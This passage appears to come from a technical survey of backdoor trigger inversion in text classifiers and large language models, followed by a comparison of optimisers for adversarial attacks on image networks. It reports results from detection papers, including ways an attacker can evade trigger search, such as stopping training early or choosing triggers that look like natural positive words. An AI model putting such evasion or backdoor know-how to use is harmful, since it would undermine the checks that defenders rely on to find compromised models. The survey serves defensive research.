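On one backdoored question-answering model, the loss under first-order swaps jumped up and down rather than falling steadily, as would happen if the estimates often pointed to the wrong token. The plain mixture quickly reached a low loss, but the loss rose when the method replaced the mixture with real tokens. Dynamic bound-scaling raised more false alarms without the falling temperature and missed more backdoors without backtracking.

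An attacker can make the planted trigger harder to recognise by stopping its training before the loss gets very small. When Shen and colleagues kept the loss at the trigger near 1, detection accuracy fell from 90–95% to 55–65%, but the trigger's success rate also fell, to 43–53%. A stronger attack, SOS, trains the model to respond only when the whole phrase is present, which narrows the region around the trigger. Detection accuracy against SOS was still 87.5%, but the threshold was chosen after seeing the losses of the same 40 models used to measure that accuracy.

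### Building the trigger one token at a time

Li and colleagues search for text triggers without using gradients over words. They test every token as a one-token trigger on a small set of clean texts and keep the best 20. They then add every token to each of these in every possible position, keep the best 20 pairs, and repeat for triples. Searching up to three tokens takes 101 times as many tests as testing single tokens alone. That is about 3 million tests per label, compared with 27 trillion for testing every three-token sequence.

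This greedy search works only if part of the trigger has some effect without the rest. A backdoor trained like SOS to need the complete phrase would give the search little indication that a partial phrase is correct.

Words that naturally suggest the target label are a bigger problem. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this in *CSO-LLM* with Flan-T5-small, a small Google language model that they trained to classify film reviews. The planted trigger, "Tell me seriously", made the model call every negative review positive. They ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". Words such as "Effective" and "adept" ranked highest, while "seriously" came 830th. The full trigger ranked only 1,892nd among the triples they scored. A word like "Magnificent" would also make a clean model more positive, so finding such words is not evidence of a backdoor.

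Banning the tokens that the poisoned model itself rates as positive would probably remove the trigger too, because the model gave "seriously" on its own a probability of at least 0.98 for "positive". In 2025 the group used the original Flan-T5, which had not been trained on reviews, to choose which tokens to ban. This removed about 3,000 tokens for each label. The method needs a trustworthy earlier version of the model, which a defender doesn't always have.

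Their other remedy is a penalty based on the model's internal activations. Inserting a candidate z into a negative review changes these activations by some vector. Another vector leads from the activations of that review to those of a genuinely positive one. If the two point the same way, the candidate probably works by making the text sound positive. The search minimises

$$J(z)=M(z)+\lambda\,C(z),$$

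where M is the average probability of the true label minus that of the target label, and C is the average cosine similarity between the two vectors.

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Seriously" rises from 830th to second place, and "Effective" falls from first to 2,354th. The exact places are uncertain because some of the printed ranks don't follow the order of the printed scores. At this λ, the ranking depends mostly on the penalty and much less on how well a token works as a trigger.

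The 2025 experiments covered five poisoned copies of Flan-T5-small. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five. The full phrase ranked first among three-token sequences in one copy and second in another, the only two copies with published rankings of such sequences. The broader 2026 tests covered four models of up to 4 billion parameters and two classification tasks, with ten poisoned models for every setting.

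The next table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, on film reviews. It gives the number of planted tokens that appeared in the recovered triggers, across 40 poisoned models for each trigger.

| Method | "Tell me seriously" (120 tokens) | "mb" (40 tokens) | Minutes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with penalty | 111 | 37 | 1,400 |
| Greedy, without penalty | 2 | 1 | not reported |
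| First-order swaps (UAT) | 12 | 20 | 75 |
| Whole words from a dictionary (PICCOLO) | 6 | not tested | 60 |
| Mixture with random sampling (GBDA) | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The penalty accounts for almost the whole gain. Without it, the same greedy search tested millions of sequences and found almost nothing, returning ordinary positive words instead. So the main obstacle in this test was the objective. The search takes about 23 hours on one A100 graphics card, 175 times as long as dynamic bound-scaling.

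The two recovered tokens are weaker evidence against dynamic bound-scaling than they seem, because a method can return a working trigger that shares no token with the planted one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also activated backdoors in large language models. But dynamic bound-scaling flagged all ten clean models in this setting as backdoored, so at least some of the triggers it found must have been natural. Li and colleagues also adapted the older methods and chose the settings themselves, and those choices may not suit these models.

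A defender who only wants to know whether a backdoor exists doesn't need to search over real tokens. Li and colleagues also tested a version that uses gradient descent to add free vectors, with the same penalty but without rounding them to words. On the same 80 poisoned models, it detected 71 backdoors in about 20 minutes each, while the greedy search detected 75. Both versions flagged one of ten clean models. With a better objective, using vectors that don't correspond to words did little harm to detection, but the defender can't use those vectors to identify what text to block.

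An attacker can evade the search by choosing trigger words that the penalty suppresses. When the planted trigger was "fabulous magnificent", both versions missed the backdoor in all ten models. Li and colleagues argue that such a backdoor is easier to notice in other ways. Twenty other positive words, used as triggers, had a median success rate of 42% on these models, compared with 13% on models with the neutral trigger. A simple filter that removes out-of-place words from the input also stopped the attack.

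### Triggers proposed by a language model

A trigger can also be a writing style or sentence structure, which a list of tokens can't describe well. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to propose the trigger for a much smaller classifier based on BERT.

Llama first reads training texts that carry the suspected target label and describes any unusual pattern in them. It then rewrites texts with other labels to include the pattern. The procedure adds the classifier's loss on the rewritten texts to Llama's instructions, and Llama revises its description. This doesn't change Llama's weights or require a gradient with respect to words. In one example, Llama identified the stray token "cf" in the first round. Its second attempt did not change the classifier's answer, but adding "cf" to the start of a review in the third round did. The whole exchange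 used 3,607 tokens.

To remove the backdoor, Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifier on texts with the proposed triggers and correct labels. Over three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, and accuracy on clean texts fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. (The paper's summary gives a reduction of 76.2%, which doesn't match its table.) With a trigger made of Bible-like phrasing, the success rate fell to between 11% and 25%. Accuracy fell much further in one case, from 90.6% to 70.3%, on film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger.

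Without the feedback, the remaining attack success rate on a hate-speech dataset was 8 to 71 points higher, depending on the trigger. But the method has an advantage over the others because the defender has the poisoned training data. In the main tests the attacker had poisoned 20% of it, so Llama could read many examples of the trigger before proposing a candidate. Someone who downloads a finished model can't use the method in this form.

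*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the suspect model to output its own trigger. The instructions describe the behaviour the trigger would cause, such as answering a request the model should refuse, so the defender still has to know which behaviour to look for.

### Models that write free text

A classifier has a short list of possible answers, so a defender can run the search once for each. But a chatbot or coding assistant can produce any text. Without some idea of the hidden behaviour, the defender has no target to put in the loss, and even a perfect optimiser would not solve that problem.

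In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The hidden behaviours include answering harmful requests, labelling harmful text as safe and writing negatively about a subject. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

Three gradient-guided searches over tokens never recovered the planted trigger. They ended on strings that weaken a model's refusals in general, much as an image search can end on a natural trigger. A simple look-up worked far better. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked.

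The look-up shows that the attack success rate can identify the trigger, but a defender couldn't run the same search unchanged, because Hughes and colleagues put the real trigger in the pool and inserted every candidate at the position used when planting the backdoor. A defender could test every possible one-token trigger, which would take several million model responses. Phrases such as "the year is 2027", one of the planted triggers, have far too many alternatives to list. In some of the models the trigger is any discussion of a particular person, so there is no fixed string to find.

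The gradient searches still showed that many poisoned models had become unusually easy to push into harmful answers. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this as a warning even if nobody finds the trigger.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner (2026) searches for the trigger in text the model has memorised. It lets the model generate text without a prompt, on the assumption that fragments of the poisoned training examples will appear. It then collects recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six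 models trained to write insecure code, whose hidden output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

Memorised fragments help much less if the trigger is a meaning instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's sampling step on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. The paper's own detection method ranked this text second of the 512, between two strings of numbers unrelated to the trigger.

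## Do other optimisers do better at the same cost?

Other optimisers usually do only slightly better, at least on image classifiers. With the same number of passes through the network, the same loss and the same starting points, replacing the gradient step with another update typically changes the success rate by less than a percentage point. The exceptions are cases where the new update removes the difficulty that stopped the old one.

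### Methods that use curvature

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used L-BFGS to find the first adversarial examples for deep networks, minimising the size of δ plus the loss for a chosen wrong label. Bubeck and colleagues credit their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, with the discovery.

L-BFGS uses curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes from place to place, to choose how far to move in each direction. Suppose the loss is $50a^2+0.5b^2$, which is steep along a and gentle along b. Gradient descent has to take short steps to avoid overshooting along a, so it makes slow progress along b. Even with the best fixed step size, it takes about 345 steps to reduce the errors in a and b by a factor of 1,000. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, which is 100 along a and 1 along b, and reaches the minimum in one step.

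For a CIFAR-10 image, the full table of curvatures has $3{,}072^2$ entries, about 9.4 million. L-BFGS stores its last few steps, typically about ten, along with the change in gradient that each one produced, and estimates the curvature from those without computing the table.

The logits of a ReLU network are linear within each small region of inputs, so there is little curvature to estimate. Within a region, the margin loss has zero curvature as long as the leading rival label stays the same, and at the kinks between regions the curvature is undefined. Bubeck and colleagues met the same problem in their proofs for random networks. They could bound the curvature by roughly $1/\sqrt d$ for smooth units (1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image, ignoring constants and logarithms), but for ReLUs they had to bound the change in the gradient directly.

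Cross-entropy does curve upwards within a region, but with ten labels it curves along at most nine of the 3,072 directions. Upward curvature suits a targeted attack like the one by Szegedy and colleagues, which minimises the loss. An untargeted attack maximises the loss, but a plain Newton step moves towards the lowest point of the curve, so the optimiser needs a safeguard that rejects such steps.

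L-BFGS can still estimate curvature in a ReLU network because it compares gradients at points some distance apart. The difference between the gradients combines the changes in slope at all the kinks between those points. But the estimate is useful only if the next step crosses similar kinks.

### Conjugate gradients

The conjugate gradient method needs even less memory than L-BFGS. It adds a multiple of the previous direction $s_{k-1}$ to the current gradient $g_k$:

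$$s_k = g_k+\beta_k s_{k-1},\qquad \beta_k=-\frac{\langle g_k,\,y\rangle}{\langle s_{k-1},\,y\rangle},\qquad y=g_{k-1}-g_k.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. On a quadratic loss with n variables, the method reaches the optimum in at most n steps if each step stops exactly at the lowest point along its direction. It would take two steps in the valley above.

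*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) turns this into the Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) attack. ACG moves each pixel by the sign of $s_k$ and sets its step size with Auto-PGD's rule.

Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (1, 0.2) at the first step and (−0.5, 0.4) at the second. The first pixel has overshot, so PGD would now lower it. In ACG, y is (1.5, −0.2) and β is 0.83/1.46 = 0.57, which gives the direction (0.07, 0.51), so both pixels keep moving up.

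When the gradient hardly changes between two steps, β becomes the ratio of two small numbers and can take almost any value. If the second gradient is (0.99, 0.26), y is (0.01, −0.06) and β is 0.0057/(−0.002) = −2.85. The new direction is (−1.86, −0.31), so ACG lowers both pixels although the gradient says to raise them. Most implementations of the method forbid a negative β, but ACG allows it. Such reversals have nothing to do with following a valley. They may be one reason why ACG visits more varied points than PGD. (If the gradient doesn't change at all, β would be 0/0, and ACG sets it to zero.)

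Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with Auto-PGD on 64 defended networks. Both attacks maximised the margin loss, used the same step-size rule and ran for 100 steps from each of five starting points. ACG succeeded on more images for 63 of the 64 networks. The median gain was about 0.45 percentage points, and all but one of the gains were below 1.2 points. The largest gain was on a network by Ding and colleagues, where ACG raised the success rate from 49.7% to 55.8%. The two attacks took about the same time.

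ACG's advantage comes mainly from reaching different labels. On CIFAR-10, the leading rival label changed during the search for 42% of images under ACG and 1.4% under Auto-PGD. When ACG succeeded and Auto-PGD failed, their searches ended with different leading rival labels 96% of the time. ACG therefore helps with the problem in the three-label example, where the margin loss led towards a label the attack couldn't reach. Attacking each rival label separately addresses the same problem, and the comparison with untargeted Auto-PGD doesn't show whether ACG would find perturbations that this approach misses.

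In a further experiment on the Ding network, using conjugate directions only until the first halving of the step size gave the full 55.8%, while using ordinary gradients for that first phase and conjugate directions for the rest gave 50.9%. The conjugate directions therefore helped at the beginning of the search, when steps of up to 2ε carry the perturbation across the whole box. This suggests that ACG doesn't work by converging faster in narrow valleys, since that should have helped most near the end, when the steps are small.

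Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, built on this by rescaling the direction and step size so that successive points lie farther apart. They report that this makes the network's outputs more varied during the search.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the model's scores can still estimate the gradient. The simplest way is to measure the loss with one pixel value raised by a small amount h, measure it again with that value lowered by h, and divide the difference by 2h. This takes two queries per pixel value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a 224-by-224 colour image. Ten steps on the larger image would take about three million queries. An attacker with access to the weights needs ten forward and ten backward passes for the same number of steps.

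Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes every pixel value at once. It draws a random list v of +1s and −1s and estimates

$$g \approx \frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h}\,v.$$

This takes two queries whatever the image size, but the estimate for each pixel includes the effects of all the others. If the loss is linear and all d gradient entries have the same magnitude, the noise in each entry is $\sqrt{d-1}$ times the signal. Averaging over n random lists reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The table shows the share of pixel values for which the estimate then has the correct sign.

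| Queries per step | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 57% |

Poor gradient estimates can still make efficient use of queries. If 55% of the signs are correct, a sign step raises the loss by about 10% as much as an exact step would, for less than 2% of the queries that pixel-by-pixel differences need. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) cites a result that fits this, in which natural evolution strategies (NES) needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than pixel-by-pixel differences. NES is a close relative of SPSA that draws its random directions from a normal distribution. Reducing the number of variables can also help. AutoZOOM, an attack that searches a compressed version of the perturbation, cut the number of queries by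 93%.

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) compared methods under a realistic limit of 10,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image. That is enough to compute one exact gradient by pixel-by-pixel differences or to take 100 noisy steps of 100 queries each. Consensus-based optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards a weighted average of their positions, needed fewer queries than NES.

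Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a random square in the image, sets the perturbation there to +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Each proposal takes one query, however large the image is. Squares work well because image networks combine neighbouring pixels, so a solid patch affects them more than the same number of scattered pixels.

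Large changes also help when the gradient is masked. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value down to a multiple of 0.1 before classifying the image. For a pixel at 0.35, the gradient is zero, and so is a finite difference with h = 0.01, because 0.34 and 0.36 both round down to 0.3. With h = 0.1, the values round down to 0.2 and 0.4, and the difference gives an estimate of the slope. Gradient-free methods that try only tiny changes can therefore fail for the same reason as gradient-based ones. They also fail if the model reports a probability rounded to exactly 1 over the whole allowed region, because every query then returns the same value.

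Zarzecki and Arabas tested seven evolutionary and similar methods with populations of 500 perturbations and up to 500 rounds, or about 250,000 evaluations per run. With ε = 0.01 on pixels from 0 to 1, the methods fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on only a few per cent of images and an ImageNet network on none. With ε = 0.2, which makes the perturbation plainly visible, most of the methods succeeded on most images. In a test by Sriramanan and colleagues, PGD with ε at about 0.03 fooled a different undefended CIFAR-10 network every time.

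Evolution may have contributed little to these results. Without a penalty on perturbation size in the objective, every successful run on CIFAR-10 had already succeeded at the first count, when the candidates were still random. Adding a small size penalty raised the genetic algorithm's success rate at ε = 0.2 from 57% to 97%. A penalty can't make more of the allowed perturbations work, so the unpenalised runs must have missed perturbations that would have worked. All seven methods used default settings, and tuning might improve their results considerably.

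Zarzecki and Arabas argue that attacks need global optimisers because the problem has many local optima. Their evidence is that a local search, run 1,000 times per image, ended at different perturbations. But the search changes one pixel value at a time and then shrinks each change separately, so its results would vary even without local optima. For example, if two pixels need a combined change of 1, the search can stop at (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on chance. The shortest solution is (0.5, 0.5), and a search that changed both pixels at once could reach it from either point, shortening the perturbation at every step.

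### Learning a distribution of triggers

Trigger inversion returns one pattern, but most backdoors respond to many. Retraining a model to ignore the recovered pattern may leave the others working. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, therefore train a small network G that turns random numbers z into triggers. In outline, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\max(0,\;\beta-S(G(z)))\big]-\lambda H(G).$$

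Here S is the model's average probability for the target label when images carry the trigger, β is the required level, and H, the entropy, measures how varied the triggers are. Once a trigger reaches β, making it stronger earns no further reward, but making the triggers more varied does. Together, several such generators with different values of β show which patterns work and how well.

Without the entropy term, a generator that always returned nine white pixels would be a perfect solution for the tolerant nine-pixel backdoor. The term forces the generator to spread its outputs over the whole set of patterns that trigger the backdoor, so the defender can retrain the model on samples from the whole set.

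A generator solves a different problem from the one narrow triggers pose. It learns from the same gradients as ordinary inversion, so it also has to reach a slope before it can learn. If the loss is flat except on one random start in 36 million, as in the harder of the two narrow examples, a generator that tries 1,000 random patterns per step would need about 36,000 steps before one of them reached the slope. Changing the optimiser doesn't create a slope either, which is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' test on narrowed triggers, where SGD, Adam and a second-order method all failed. A fair comparison would also let ordinary inversion use the computation spent on training the generators to try more starting points.

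### What a fair comparison needs

Attacks that run for the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute, because some need several passes per step. In one widely used library, two attacks compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes where one would do. They get fewer steps under a fixed limit on passes. Other attacks use some of their passes for restarts or for tuning their own settings.

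Two optimisers given the same number of passes can still differ in the loss, the starting points, the step size and the rule for choosing which point to return. ACG's comparison with Auto-PGD held all of these fixed, but many comparisons don't. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that the Frank–Wolfe method lowered accuracy more than PGD did on three types of model and two datasets. Frank–Wolfe finds the point in the allowed region that is best according to the current gradient, then moves part of the way towards it, so it never leaves the region and needs no projection. Under the max norm, that point is always a corner, chosen by the sign of the gradient. The two methods then differ mainly in how far they move, so PGD with a well-tuned step size might do as well. The paper suggests adaptive step sizes as the next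 improvement.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the network counts the passes and stores the best adversarial example, even if the attack returns a worse one. The attacks keep their default settings, so the benchmark doesn't equalise tuning or the choice of loss.

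The score, called optimality, compares each attack with the best result that any of the attacks found for each image. Plot the network's accuracy against ε, and let the box be the rectangle whose height is the clean accuracy and whose width is the ε at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero. Then

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\text{box}-\text{area under this attack's curve}}{\text{box}-\text{area under the combined curve}}.$$

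If the box has an area of 9, and the areas under the combined curve and the attack's own curve are 4 and 4.5, the score is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 4), or 90%. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the collection did better.

The table shows results under the max norm, averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. BIM is the basic iterated sign attack. As PDPGD runs, it adjusts the balance between fooling the model and keeping δ small.

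| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted at several labels | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| BIM | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| PDPGD | 90.8% | 98.2% |

Auto-PGD leads even though it runs at a fixed ε and so has to divide the 2,000 passes it is allowed among about ten trials to find the smallest ε that works. The simple sign attack is only 3 points behind on CIFAR-10 and about 1 point behind the leader on ImageNet. A single sign step scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10.

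Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, including those for other measures of perturbation size. None of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size, and only a few use momentum or Adam. AttackBench does not include L-BFGS, ACG or gradient-free attacks.

### The optimiser or everything else?

Two versions of the same attack can differ much more than two optimisers do. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues measured an optimality of 97% for one implementation of Auto-PGD, which used the DLR loss, and 39% for the original code, which used cross-entropy. The loss may not explain the whole gap, since the two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10. In a third library, Auto-PGD made five random starts instead of one. This used up the passes before the attack could try smaller perturbations, and in one CIFAR-10 test its score fell from 91% to 26%.

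Changing the loss also gains more than changing the step direction. With 100 steps and one starting point, ACG gained an average of 0.4 points over Auto-PGD on 42 CIFAR-10 networks, and more than a quarter of the total gain came from the Ding network. Antoniou and colleagues switched the loss halfway and gained 1.4 points on 15 CIFAR-10 networks, also with 100 steps and one start. The sets of networks differ, but both consist of defended models.

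In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use a program to allocate a fixed number of passes. It starts with nothing and repeatedly adds whichever option improves optimality most per pass: a longer run, another optimiser, another loss, a restart or a run aimed at a particular label. They built the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. The table compares the combinations' average optimality on those 13 with AutoAttack's.

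| Size of δ measured by | AutoAttack | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Length of δ | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |

Under the max norm, AutoAttack was already so close to the best known result that there was little room for improvement. The improvement is larger when the limit applies to the length of δ, where the combination with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks.

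The comparison slightly favours the new combinations. The reference for 100% is the best result from the collection of attacks the program chose from, which doesn't include AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at only ten values of ε per network and joined the results with straight lines. Where accuracy falls steeply and then levels off, these lines lie above the true curve and make AutoAttack look weaker. This could explain part of a gap of a few tenths of a point.

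Under the max norm with 8,000 passes, the program used two optimisers, a version of Auto-PGD and one called FMN, and ran Auto-PGD with both cross-entropy and DLR. It used 5,600 of the passes for restarts. It added a third optimiser, PDPGD, only when it had 12,000 passes. A second loss and more restarts were therefore a better use of passes than a third optimiser, although none of these additions helped much. Tripling the passes from 4,000 to 12,000 raised average optimality by only 0.3 points.
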